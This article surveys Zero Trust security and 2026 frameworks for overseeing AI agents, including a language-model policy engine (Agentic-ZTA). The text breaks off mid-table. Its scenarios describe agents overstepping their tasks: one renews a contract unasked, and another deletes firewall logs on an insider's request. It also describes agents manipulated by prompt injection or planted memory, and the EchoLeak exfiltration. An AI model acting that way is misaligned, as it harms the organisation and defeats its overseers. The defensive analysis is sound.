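# Zero Trust for AI-driven security: verification and human oversight of automated decisions

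## Zero Trust and automated security decisions

Zero Trust is a security design that checks each request for access instead of trusting users, devices or programs because of where they sit on a network. It replaced an older design in which an organisation put a strong barrier around its internal network and let anything inside move about fairly freely. A Zero Trust network requires an enormous number of small decisions, such as whether to accept a login, whether a laptop is healthy enough to open the payroll system, or whether to cut off a session that has started to look odd. Staff could not make them all by hand, so software makes most of them.

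An automated security decision is a verdict or action that software produces without a person deciding first, such as allowing a login, blocking a file, isolating a machine or closing an alert. For years, that software mostly followed rules engineers had written. Security teams now also use AI models to make these decisions, and sometimes let the models carry them out. Because Zero Trust is designed to check everything, this raises the question of who or what checks the AI.

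### How organisations gave up on the trusted network

The older design relied on a perimeter of firewalls between the internal network and the internet. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference document on the subject, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) identify lateral movement as the design's main weakness. An intruder who gets past the perimeter can move from the first compromised machine to others with little resistance. The perimeter had also become hard to define, because staff worked from home and on their own phones, and company data sat in cloud services that the company did not own.

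*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a 2026 critique of the AI company Anthropic's white paper on AI agents, traces the ideas behind Zero Trust to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, least privilege, gives a user or program only the access its task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that saved time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Much of Zero Trust amounts to applying these two principles to a whole company's network.

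The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate technology customers and vendors formed around the start of 2004, challenged perimeter-based security itself. It called the change "de-perimeterisation", which *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a blog post from the group's early days, reports as a plan for working and trading beyond existing perimeters. By May 2007 the group had a list of "commandments", one of which held that every device must be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. The list still gave boundary firewalls a role in basic protection. When the group disbanded in November 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for its parent organisation, called de-perimeterisation an established fact. This was premature as a description of practice, since a year later Ward (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp* that virtually every company used firewalls to enforce perimeter security.

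*Zero Trust Implementation in the Emerging Technologies Era* (Weinberg and Cohen, 2024) credits the phrase "zero trust" to Stephen Paul Marsh, who used it in a 1994 doctoral thesis on trust as something a computer could calculate. The generally accepted origin of the security model is a 2010 report by John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, according to ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025).

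*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) takes its title from an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. Its main example is Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to the credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report he could obtain. He left the job in 2000, but the thefts continued until 2002 because he had programmed a laptop to keep downloading reports. About 30,000 identities were stolen, and losses reached at least $2.7 million. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, noticed the thefts after the bureaus had failed to. A perimeter could not stop the thefts because the passwords were genuine, but checking who was using them, and from which machine, might have.

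Kindervag concluded from cases like this that security staff trusted a lot and verified very little, and he turned the slogan "trust but verify" into "verify and never trust". The model required secure access to every resource regardless of location, strictly enforced least privilege, and inspection and logging of all traffic. The plan included automated decisions from the start, since Kindervag said automation could keep much of this from becoming burdensome.

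Google gave the first well-known demonstration of Zero Trust at scale. Its system, BeyondCorp, treated the internal network as no more trustworthy than the internet. According to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, Google began rethinking its internal security after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. *The Evolution of Zero Trust Architecture (ZTA) from Concept to Implementation* (Nasiruzzaman, Ali and colleagues, 2025) dates the system's development to 2011 and its full deployment across Google's office network to 2017.

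*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which a component called the Trust Inferer sorted every device into a tier, using records from more than 15 sources that together sent about three million changes a day. Each application required a minimum tier. A laptop that lacked some minor patches lost access to some business applications, and one whose antivirus software reported an infection might reach only the services that could repair it. A change usually took effect in under a second. The decisions depended on the accuracy of the records, and many of the failures had mundane causes. Typing errors and swapped identifiers in the inventory locked legitimate devices out, and repairs that moved parts between machines could leave one record describing two computers.

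In August 2020, NIST published SP 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, which gave the field a common vocabulary. (Weinberg and Cohen date it to 2018, which is wrong for the finished version.) US government policy followed, though it was less sweeping than some accounts suggest. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that civilian agencies had to meet a set of initial objectives by 2024 and that the Department of Defense requires 91 specific activities by 2027, but neither deadline requires a mature system.

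### The three principles and one access request

Microsoft, whose wording is now widespread, reduces Zero Trust to three principles:

- Verify explicitly: authenticate and authorise every request, using all the available data.
- Use least privilege: grant only the access a task needs, and only for as long as it needs it.
- Assume breach: design as if an intruder were already inside, and keep the blast radius small, meaning the most damage that a compromised account, machine or agent could do.

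The NIST document lists seven more detailed tenets and describes the components that implement them. Suppose a finance employee opens the company's payments system from a company laptop. The employee, the laptop and the application together make up the subject, NIST's term for whatever is requesting access. The policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the payments system and carries out the decision to allow or deny access. In one common layout, it has two parts, a small program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the payments system. NIST calls the small program a "device agent", an older use of "agent" that is unrelated to AI.

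The enforcement point forwards the request to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection accordingly.

The policy engine uses evidence from several sources. An identity system holds the employee's role and account details. A diagnostics system reports whether the laptop has its patches and whether it carries unapproved software. Threat-intelligence feeds list newly discovered malware and attacks, and activity logs show what the account and the laptop have done recently. The engine weighs this evidence using a procedure NIST calls the trust algorithm. If the engine approves the request, the administrator gives both halves of the enforcement point what they need to connect, such as a session key, and encrypted data begins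 to flow. The approval covers only this resource, so an employee who next wants the personnel files has to pass another check.

The first approval does not last indefinitely. The organisation's policy may require a new check after a set time, when the employee requests further access or tries to change a record, or when monitoring detects unusual behaviour. The administrator can then pause the session until the employee authenticates again, or have the enforcement point end it.

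Zero Trust still leaves some trust in place. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody checks them again. They recommend moving the checkpoint as close to the resource as possible to keep that area small. They also concede that an attacker with an employee's valid credentials and company machine may still reach whatever that employee is allowed to reach. Zero Trust should stop the attacker from going further, but it offers less protection for the payments system if the stolen account belongs to someone in finance.

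### What AI decides in security work

Access requests are only part of the flow. Most organisations of any size also have a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch for attacks and respond to them. Three kinds of tool matter most:

- Event collection, usually under the name security information and event management (SIEM), gathers logs from across the organisation so that analysts and software can search them for signs of attack.
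- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches what programs do on individual laptops and servers, and can intervene there.
- Automated response, often sold as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), runs a prepared sequence of steps across several systems when certain conditions hold.

AI can take over four kinds of security decisions. It can issue malware verdicts, judging whether a file or running program is malicious. It can triage alerts, closing some and escalating others for investigation. It can contribute to access decisions or make them outright. It can also order containment, for example by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account.

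At these points, an AI can wrongly close an alert, which leaves an intruder in place with nobody investigating, or wrongly order containment, which stops an innocent person's work, possibly during an urgent task. Rose and colleagues rank these errors, missed attacks and false alarms, as the biggest risk of using automated technology to configure and enforce policy. They suggest regular retuning to correct mistaken decisions.

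Zero Trust itself increases the demand for AI-driven security systems. Weinberg and Cohen observe that it produces more data, from more sources and in finer detail, than the perimeter model did, all of which must be analysed. Much of the traffic on a modern network is also encrypted, so human analysts cannot read it. Rose and colleagues propose using machine learning to classify this traffic as valid or possibly malicious from features that remain visible, such as its source and destination. These are good reasons to use AI, but they have no bearing on how often its verdicts are right.

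### Two meanings of AI in Zero Trust

Discussions of "AI and Zero Trust" often mix up two subjects. One is AI as a working part of the Zero Trust system, which Weinberg and Cohen examine. They sort the ways defenders use AI into access decisions, identity verification, attack detection and monitoring.

In the other, the Zero Trust system has to check the AI. A company might use an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, to handle invoices. The agent has an account and requests access to files much as an employee would. Microsoft therefore lists AI among the things whose identity a company must confirm before granting access. In its guidance on Zero Trust for AI, Microsoft warns that an agent with too much access, or a manipulated one, can behave like a "double agent" against the organisation it works for. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* argues that none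 of this calls for a new strategy. It treats "least agency", a proposal to also limit what an agent may do and set how closely a human watches it, as an extension of least privilege.

An AI agent that does security work supplies verdicts that inform the decision point, and its own requests should pass through the decision point like any other user's. To judge an alert, it has to read logs, and to contain an attack, it has to send commands to the systems that control machines and accounts. It therefore needs its own account, with more privileges than most employees have.

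In 2020, Rose and colleagues noted that organisations were already deploying AI and other software agents to manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They described how such agents should prove their identity as an open issue. An agent might need only a software key where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity. An attacker who stole the key could impersonate the agent. Even without the key, an attacker who could interact with the agent might trick it into granting access or carrying out a task on the attacker's behalf.

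The double role also creates a risk of circularity. If a decision point accepts a containment order solely on the verdict of the agent that requested it, it has confirmed the agent's identity but not whether the order is justified. A useful check needs either evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the raw record from the laptop, or a rule about which actions the agent may take.

### The suspicious program on the finance laptop

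For example, a company's security operations centre (SOC) might use an AI agent to triage alerts. The endpoint-detection software on a finance employee's laptop raises an alert about a program it does not recognise. The agent checks the recent activity of the laptop and the employee's account and concludes that the program is probably hostile. It proposes isolating the laptop from the network and revoking the employee's credentials.

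The proposal combines isolating the laptop with revoking credentials because the intruder may have access through both. Isolation cuts off the program on the laptop, but if the program has already copied a password or login token, the attacker can still use that credential from another computer. Revoking the credentials prevents this, provided the system ends open sessions as well as refusing new ones. Revocation alone would leave the hostile program running on a machine that still has a network connection.

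In NIST's terms, the agent requests that the policy administrator close connections and that the identity system withdraw an account. Google's system made a cruder version of the first decision in 2016, when it could restrict a device based on an infection report alone. It followed a written rule that an engineer could read in advance. The triage agent instead weighs evidence, some of which the attacker may have written. The suspicious program could contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in an AI's input that the AI follows as an instruction. That text could describe the file as a harmless update.

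If the agent is right, every minute of delay gives the intruder more time with an account that can reach the payments system. If it is wrong, the company has locked an employee out of their work, perhaps on the day payroll is due, because of a harmless program the software had not encountered before.

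## What the "Zero Trust for AI" frameworks propose

Four frameworks that apply Zero Trust to AI agents appeared between February and May 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one in February, and Microsoft followed in March. Six government cyber agencies issued joint guidance on 1 May, and Anthropic announced its own guide later that month. The frameworks cover all kinds of agents, including those that pay invoices or answer customers, so a security team has to work out how much of the advice suits an agent that judges alerts, like the one in the finance laptop example.

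### Least privilege and least agency

All four frameworks keep the rule of least privilege. An agent can obey that rule and still do harm, because it chooses how to use the access it has. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks) proposed "least agency" as a further limit. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. Under least agency, an organisation also limits what the agent may do with its access, how often it may do it, and how much it may decide for itself.

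Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author has a role in OWASP's agent project, gives the example of a company that lets an agent read its customer database and send emails. Both permissions may be appropriate for the agent's job. But after a prompt injection or an unexpected chain of reasoning, the agent could email customer records to an outsider and still pass every access check.

The newsletter's remedy is to give agents narrower tools. An agent that can write its own database queries can request the whole customer table, while one that can only fill in the blanks of a fixed query may be limited to looking up one customer at a time. The same reasoning applies to the triage agent. It needs the command that isolates machines, so least privilege lets it have that command. A least-agency rule could let it isolate one employee laptop per alert and block attempts to isolate fifty laptops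 or a payroll server.

People use the term "least agency" loosely. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* defines it as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which a reader could easily mistake for least privilege. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guide, defines it more precisely, as restricting what each of an agent's tools can do, how often and where. A company that only reduces permissions may believe it has adopted least agency while its email agent remains as dangerous as before.

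### The four frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance published *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) on 2 February as an open specification that anyone may use and adapt. Josh Woodruff, a research fellow at the Alliance, wrote it for security engineers, enterprise architects and business leaders. It consists of five questions that an organisation should be able to answer about every agent, each with its own controls:

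- "Who are you?" The agent has a unique identity tied to a cryptographic credential, a named owner, a stated purpose and a machine-readable list of its capabilities.
- "What are you doing?" Software logs every action under the agent's identity, learns what its normal activity looks like and flags departures. Staff can retrieve the agent's reasons for a decision.
- "What are you eating? What are you serving?" Filters check incoming data for prompt injection and outgoing data for personal information.
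- "Where can you go?" The organisation lists the resources and actions it permits, and caps both the number of operations in a given period and the impact of any single one.
- "What if you go rogue?" The system halts the agent after repeated failures, and a person can stop it in under a second. Where possible, the organisation can also undo what the agent did.

Woodruff recommends building the controls over five weeks, starting with identity, and letting agents earn autonomy through four levels. He gives alert triage as a suitable job for the lowest level, where an agent can only read and report, and "autonomous security incident response" as an example of the highest.

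Microsoft's version is more a set of tools for its customers' security and IT teams than a single document. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced it in March 2026, including a new AI section in the company's Zero Trust Workshop, a structured planning exercise. The workshop now covers 700 controls for everything from laptops to networks, but the announcement gives no separate count for AI. The AI section covers how an organisation manages agents' identities and access, protects the data that AI uses and produces, and monitors AI activity. Microsoft also published a reference architecture, a diagram of where the controls belong.

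In June, Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* added AI checks to an automated assessment tool. The tool inspects the settings and activity of a customer's Microsoft systems and produces a ranked list of things to fix, which the workshop turns into a 12-to-24-month plan. The June release also covers securing an agent's memory and recording where each stored item came from. An attacker who plants an instruction in memory can influence later tasks. A company can use the assessment to quickly find an agent with too much access. A good result shows that the settings match Microsoft's recommendations, which is weaker evidence of security than a failed attempt to manipulate the agent.

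The government guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is the most cautious of the four. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: CISA, the US civilian cyber agency; the US National Security Agency (NSA); and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents.

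The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They even suggest checking whether a company could drop a repetitive process altogether instead of handing it to an agent. For the agents that remain, they recommend:

- a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, and a registry that denies access to any agent not listed in it
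- credentials that expire when the job is done
- a central policy decision point that checks every request as the agent makes it
- logs that agents cannot alter
- human approval before high-impact actions, under rules that people set and the agent cannot change.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they want a check on every request. A company connects another supplier's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and approves broad access once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored approvals, the attacker can use the agent to reach functions that manage customer accounts, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about remembering the results of earlier checks, and their warning applies here almost unchanged.

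In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has write access across the file system and accepts such instructions from people outside the privileged IT group. The patch is legitimate, but deleting the logs destroys evidence that a SOC would need to investigate an intrusion. Least privilege would have prevented much of this, since an agent that installs patches has no need to alter firewall logs. The agencies' remedies go a little further and hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

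A security team that followed the agencies' main recommendation literally could hardly use a triage agent. Such an agent reads detailed records of what employees do, and revoking someone's credentials is not a low-risk action. The guidance has no separate advice for agents that defend networks.

### Anthropic's guide and its tiers

Anthropic's announcement *Zero Trust for AI agents* (27 May 2026) introduces a guide for security and risk leaders. According to jc-aiwiki, the guide is 34 pages long, and its later parts are written for architects and engineers. The guide describes the main threats to agents, grades controls in three tiers, sets out an eight-phase implementation plan and ends with advice on running security operations with AI.

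Sources disagree about what the tiers are called. Anthropic's announcement lists them as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by Pomerium, which sells access-control software, lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium quotes Anthropic's prediction in the guide that today's Advanced controls will become the Enterprise standard and today's Enterprise controls the Foundation. Resilient Cyber also refers to an Enterprise tier with an Advanced tier above it. The guide's own names are therefore Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and the announcement is wrong. The difference matters in practice because "Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement but the top tier in the guide.

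According to Pomerium, the Foundation tier is the minimum for small deployments. Each agent has a cryptographic identity and short-lived access tokens, and the system denies any request that no rule allows. Most organisations should aim for the Enterprise tier, where the agent and the service it contacts prove their identities to each other. At this tier, every agent also runs in its own sandbox (an environment that limits what it can reach), and permissions can depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the sensitivity of the data. The Advanced tier is for settings where a breach would have severe consequences. It keeps an agent's keys in dedicated hardware and rechecks its authorisation at every action.

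Many companies still let programs log in with static API keys, which are in effect passwords that rarely change. Anthropic no longer accepts these even at Foundation, the guide's lowest tier, because an attacker using AI to analyse code would find them quickly. A company that only changes its keys on a schedule should treat this as a known gap.

For security operations, Anthropic proposes what it calls "Agentic SOAR", automated response in which agents can also deal with situations that no prepared script covers. Black & White Path's summary of the guide, *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook*, describes an agent placed in front of each alert queue with read-only access to the logs. The agent gathers and correlates evidence, and analysts handle only the alerts that need judgement. Anthropic leaves the decision to contain an attack to people.

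This is close to the finance-laptop example. Read-only access makes the agent much safer because it cannot lock anyone out, but it still makes a security decision when it chooses which alerts need an analyst's judgement. If it misreads the evidence on the laptop, it could keep analysts from ever seeing a real intrusion.

### What each framework checks

The frameworks differ mainly in when they repeat a check and in how far they consider agents that do security work.

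| Framework | What it checks | When | Who or what does the checking | AI that makes security decisions, or agents in general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, February 2026 | Identity, behaviour, data in and out, reach, readiness for failure | Continuously, and before any increase in autonomy | Monitoring and policy software; business owners and security staff approve promotions | Agents in general, with alert triage and incident response among the examples |
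| Microsoft, March and June 2026 | Agents' identity, behaviour and access; settings of the customer's systems | Continuously in principle; settings when the customer runs the assessment | Microsoft's tools, with the customer's staff or a consulting partner | AI systems and agents in general |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | Identity, authorisation, whether the agent's code is unmodified, inputs and outputs | At every request, with new proof of identity before each privileged one | A central policy decision point and independent monitors; people for high-impact actions | Agents in general, for low-risk tasks only |
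| Anthropic, May 2026 | Identity, permissions, tool use, inputs and outputs, memory, configuration | At every action in the Advanced tier | The service that receives the request, plus monitoring software; people decide on containment | Agents in general, with a separate part on security operations |

Most of these checks establish whether an agent is allowed to act. They would confirm that the triage agent is the real one, that it may isolate laptops and that it is behaving much as it did last week, but it could pass them all and still be wrong about the program on the laptop. The agencies come closest to addressing this by recommending confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. For the laptop, that might mean comparing the agent's description of the program with the endpoint software's record. They also suggest having agents check one another's outputs, which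 helps less if the same planted text can mislead the checking agent too.

### Standards for agent identity

Every framework requires agents to have their own identities, but there is no agreed standard for what such an identity should contain. Rose and colleagues called this an open issue in 2020. NIST returned to it on 5 February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which sets out questions for industry instead of requirements. NIST asks, for example, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and what would count as strong authentication for an agent.

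NIST (2026) took comments on the paper until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session about them. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A demonstration project is planned.

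For now, each framework recommends existing technology. Woodruff starts with signed web tokens, a common way to keep a user logged in to a website. The government agencies suggest several options, including the certificate systems that companies use for servers. All of these can prove that a request came from the holder of a particular key, but they don't settle harder questions, such as whether an agent is still the same agent after its owner replaces the underlying model.

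The NSA began publishing its Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines in January 2026. The agencies' reading list includes the primer and the volume on the first phase, "discovery", along with separate NSA documents on AI security. According to Black & White Path and jc-aiwiki, Anthropic also drew on the guidelines.

### Sources and commercial interests

Anthropic's guide has attracted the most criticism. In *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, the security writer Rick Howard objects that it has no named authors and cites no sources, and he calls such a white paper a commercial. He found errors in its history of Zero Trust and its account of US government deadlines. He thinks these errors matter because readers who cannot trace the guide's other claims can judge its quality only by the claims they can check. Howard still considers the security content competent.

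The guide names outside standards, including NIST's and OWASP's, as jc-aiwiki notes, so readers can compare its recommended controls with those documents even without references. The missing references matter more for factual claims. Anthropic states that AI has cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a working attack from months to hours. Much of the guide's urgency depends on this claim, but the guide cites no source that readers could use to check which vulnerabilities the claim covers or how the change was measured.

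Anthropic sells the agents that its guide explains how to secure. Howard says the implementation chapters keep adding tips about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and he found them closer to a feature list than to instructions. Other companies also have an interest in the guide. AppGate's *Impossible, Not Tedious* matches the vendor's product to each part of the framework, and Pomerium ends its summary by inviting readers to see how its software can help them reach the Advanced level.

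The other industry frameworks have similar commercial ties. Microsoft's assessment examines Microsoft systems, and the June announcement explains how partner firms can use it to turn "broad security interest" into work for customers. Woodruff runs MassiveScale.AI, which offers training, certification and help with implementing his framework. However, his specification is free, and he says a company can build it from open-source parts.

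The government agencies have no product to sell, yet they recommend many of the same things as Anthropic, including short-lived credentials, a separate identity for each agent and isolation between agents. This agreement suggests that the companies' advice is sound despite their commercial interest, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the agencies and the companies rely on the same documents from NIST and OWASP. Commercial interest is most likely to affect what a framework leaves out. For example, only the agencies tell readers to consider whether they need an agent at all.

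### Whether the old principles were enough

Howard also objects that Zero Trust "didn't need a rewrite" for agents, since a strategy built on sound principles should accommodate new technology. Much of the field agrees. Microsoft wrote of its three principles that "these aren't new", and the government agencies advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Some claims of novelty also understate what earlier frameworks did. Woodruff contrasts agents with traditional frameworks that establish trust once and then maintain it. This describes the old perimeter model fairly well, but NIST's Zero Trust design already included repeated session checks in 2020.

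Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, also finds nothing new in Anthropic's guide, but he disagrees with Howard that the old methods are adequate. He believes they were designed for slower and more predictable systems, and he doubts that companies can apply them to agents in time. He argues that the controls cost money and disrupt business, that products from different vendors do not work together, and that the agents will have changed by the time a company has installed everything. He also expects that companies will have to remove people from most of the control process for it to keep up. The government agencies want more human approval, and the two positions cannot both be right for the same kind of action.

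Resilient Cyber makes the best case for writing the frameworks anyway. It accepts that the principles still hold but argues that they apply differently to an agent than to an employee at a laptop. An agent may respond differently to the same input each time, and text in a document can redirect it, so "verify explicitly" has to cover its behaviour as well as its login. Anthropic's tiers also specify whether, say, changing an API key every 90 days is good enough, which general principles leave each company to decide.

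Some specialists have found the frameworks useful for this reason. Howard reports that Sean Connelly, who co-wrote NIST's 2020 document, recommended Anthropic's guide for its support of least agency. *Diving into an Agentic AI Taxonomy*, an article in a Zero Trust newsletter, uses Woodruff's framework to analyse types of agent and welcomes Anthropic's as a starting point for measuring a company's progress. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* singles out the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious.

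Resilient Cyber is less optimistic that companies can follow the advice. CISA's model of Zero Trust progress has four stages, and the newsletter, whose writer spent years working with US federal agencies, judges that most organisations are still between the first and second. They have old systems that cannot support modern identity checks, and networks that were not designed to be divided up. Such a company may be able to give its triage agent a cryptographic identity within a few weeks, as Woodruff proposes. But if the systems the agent commands accept orders from any program on the internal network, an attacker can bypass the agent and send the orders directly.

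*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* (2026), an article in a newsletter about AI agents in business, praises the guide's treatment of identity, sandboxing and logging but argues that it does not settle who authorises each action an agent takes after logging in. The article proposes a separate authority that issues a short-lived grant for one operation, such as running the tests in one code repository for the next five minutes. The tool that carries out the operation would reject any request without a valid grant.

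Anthropic's Advanced tier evaluates authorisation at every action, so the gap is narrower than the article suggests. But an action can be within an agent's permissions and still outside its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A system that checks only the vendor and the amount would approve the payment however often it repeated the check. OpenAI recommends tying the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

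For the finance laptop, such a grant could let the triage agent isolate only that machine, and only in response to that alert. An agent compromised by a prompt injection could not use the grant to shut down the rest of the finance department. But the grant would not protect an employee whose harmless program the agent had wrongly flagged as malicious, because isolating the laptop was part of the task.

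### Evidence that the frameworks work

None of the four frameworks includes outcome measurements, such as a comparison of security incidents before and after adoption or between adopters and non-adopters. OpenAI's guide has none either.

Woodruff's framework includes a story about an unnamed healthcare IT team. After a near miss with an automated process that had too much access, the team gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose actions for people to approve. Staff approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. Woodruff also reports less risk and faster work, but gives no figures for either. The approval rate could be that high because the agent was nearly always right or because busy staff had stopped checking.

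Microsoft's customer stories from Ford and the Swedish bank SEB cover their use of its Zero Trust products in general and contain no results for AI agents. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the detailed summaries of its guide include results from companies that have used the guide. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic presents the guide as material for a company's own evaluation and disclaims any assurance of security.

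There is better evidence that the dangers are real. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a specific attack or failure for six of its ten risks. In one of these attacks, EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an AI assistant quietly extract data. Cases like these justify looking for controls, but they cannot show that a particular control would have stopped the attack.

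The government agencies attribute the lack of results to the limits of current methods for evaluating agents. They write that these methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

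Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide recommends tracking dwell time and coverage before investing in any other kind of detection. Dwell time is how long an anomaly goes on before a person notices it, and coverage is the share of alerts that a person or tool investigates. A company could record both before and after it introduced a triage agent, but neither would be enough to judge the agent's verdicts. If the agent investigated every alert and dismissed the intrusion on the finance laptop as a harmless update, coverage would be 100%, and nobody could record the dwell time for that attack until someone found the intruder another way.

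## AI as the component that grants or denies access

NIST's design lets each organisation choose how its policy engine weighs the evidence for a request. Several research groups have since tried using a language model for this. The triage agent in the finance laptop example only proposed actions, and a separate decision point could reject them. In these systems the AI is the decision point, so a wrong decision directly opens or closes a connection.

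### The trust algorithm

Rose and colleagues describe two ways for the trust algorithm to combine the policy engine's evidence. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource. For the payments system, the conditions might include a job in finance, a second proof of identity and a fully patched company laptop. A score-based algorithm gives each source of evidence a value and a weight, combines them into a trust score, and compares the score with a threshold for the resource. If the score is low, the engine could still let the employee read payment records but not change them.

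The two methods can produce different decisions when the evidence conflicts. If the laptop fails one condition, a criteria-based algorithm refuses the request, but a score-based algorithm may still approve it if the other evidence is good enough.

Trust algorithms also differ in how much history they use. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster but can miss an attacker who only does what the stolen account is allowed to do. A contextual algorithm also uses the account's recent activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The employee has permission to open every record, so only the pattern is suspicious. They prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them and see an advantage in combining them with scores, which adapt faster than rules that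 administrators have to edit. They also expect a tuning phase after installation, during which the system refuses some legitimate requests and administrators adjust the weights.

Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that software used for automated administration could mistake attacks for normal activity or be tricked by an attacker. That risk matters even more when the software is the policy engine itself. No two resources can communicate without the decision point's approval, so Rose and colleagues wanted organisations to monitor it, log every change to its configuration and audit those changes. An engineer can audit a list of criteria by reading it, but reading a language model's prompt gives a much poorer idea of what the model will decide.

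### Earlier machine-learned access control

Researchers were training software to make access decisions well before they had language models. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj et al., 2026) lists examples going back to a 2006 system that classified users by their login times and features of their passwords. Later researchers used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to judge requests for cloud resources. In 2022 a neural network learned to make decisions directly from data about users and resources, without written policies. These systems produced a verdict but no reasons, which made them hard to audit. A language model can write an explanation for each decision, which is a large part of its appeal.

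### How Agentic-ZTA makes a decision

Agentic-ZTA, published in October 2026, uses language-model agents for every step from access request to enforcement. Roy and colleagues tested it on a simulated battlefield network where two nations, a headquarters and a partner force share data from drones, sensors and vehicles. Each zone of the network has a gateway that acts as its policy enforcement point.

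A policy engine agent coordinates eight specialist agents. Three of them are "core" agents, which check identity, certificates and threats, and any of the three can veto a request. The other five are "supporting" agents, which cover device health, data-access policy, regulatory compliance, activity logs and security events. They can only contribute scores. A request goes through these steps:

1. The gateway intercepts the request and adds details about the user, device, certificate and session.
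2. The policy engine agent chooses which core agents to run. Each one looks up as many as five relevant rules in its own policy collection. It then returns a recommendation to allow or deny, a trust score from 0 to 1, and its confidence in that assessment, also from 0 to 1.
3. If any core agent recommends denial, the system refuses the request immediately. It also refuses if no core agent responds.
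4. Otherwise, the policy engine agent runs the supporting agents it considers relevant, which return the same three items.
5. The system combines all the scores into an average that gives more weight to confident agents: T = Σcᵢsᵢ / Σcᵢ, where sᵢ is an agent's trust score and cᵢ its confidence.
6. The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for the destination zone. The paper's examples are 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one.
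7. After an approval, the policy engine agent issues an access token. After a refusal, it revokes the device's certificate and isolates the session. It notifies an operator in both cases, but nobody has to approve the action.

The system rechecks an open session every ten minutes, using the same agents. If T has fallen below the threshold, the system revokes the certificate. A change in policy or circumstances can also trigger a check sooner.

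In NIST's terms, this is a hybrid, because the vetoes work like criteria and the rest is a score. But a core agent can veto a request only if the policy engine agent selects that agent to run. In each of the paper's two main demonstrations, the policy engine agent ran two of the three core agents, leaving out the certificate agent in one and the threat agent in the other.

### How the average can hide an alarm

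Suppose a finance employee's laptop requests access to a payments system with a threshold of 0.85. None of the core agents flags the request, but the device-health agent detects signs that someone has tampered with the laptop's software.

| Agent | Trust score | Confidence | Score × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (core) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Threat detection (core) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
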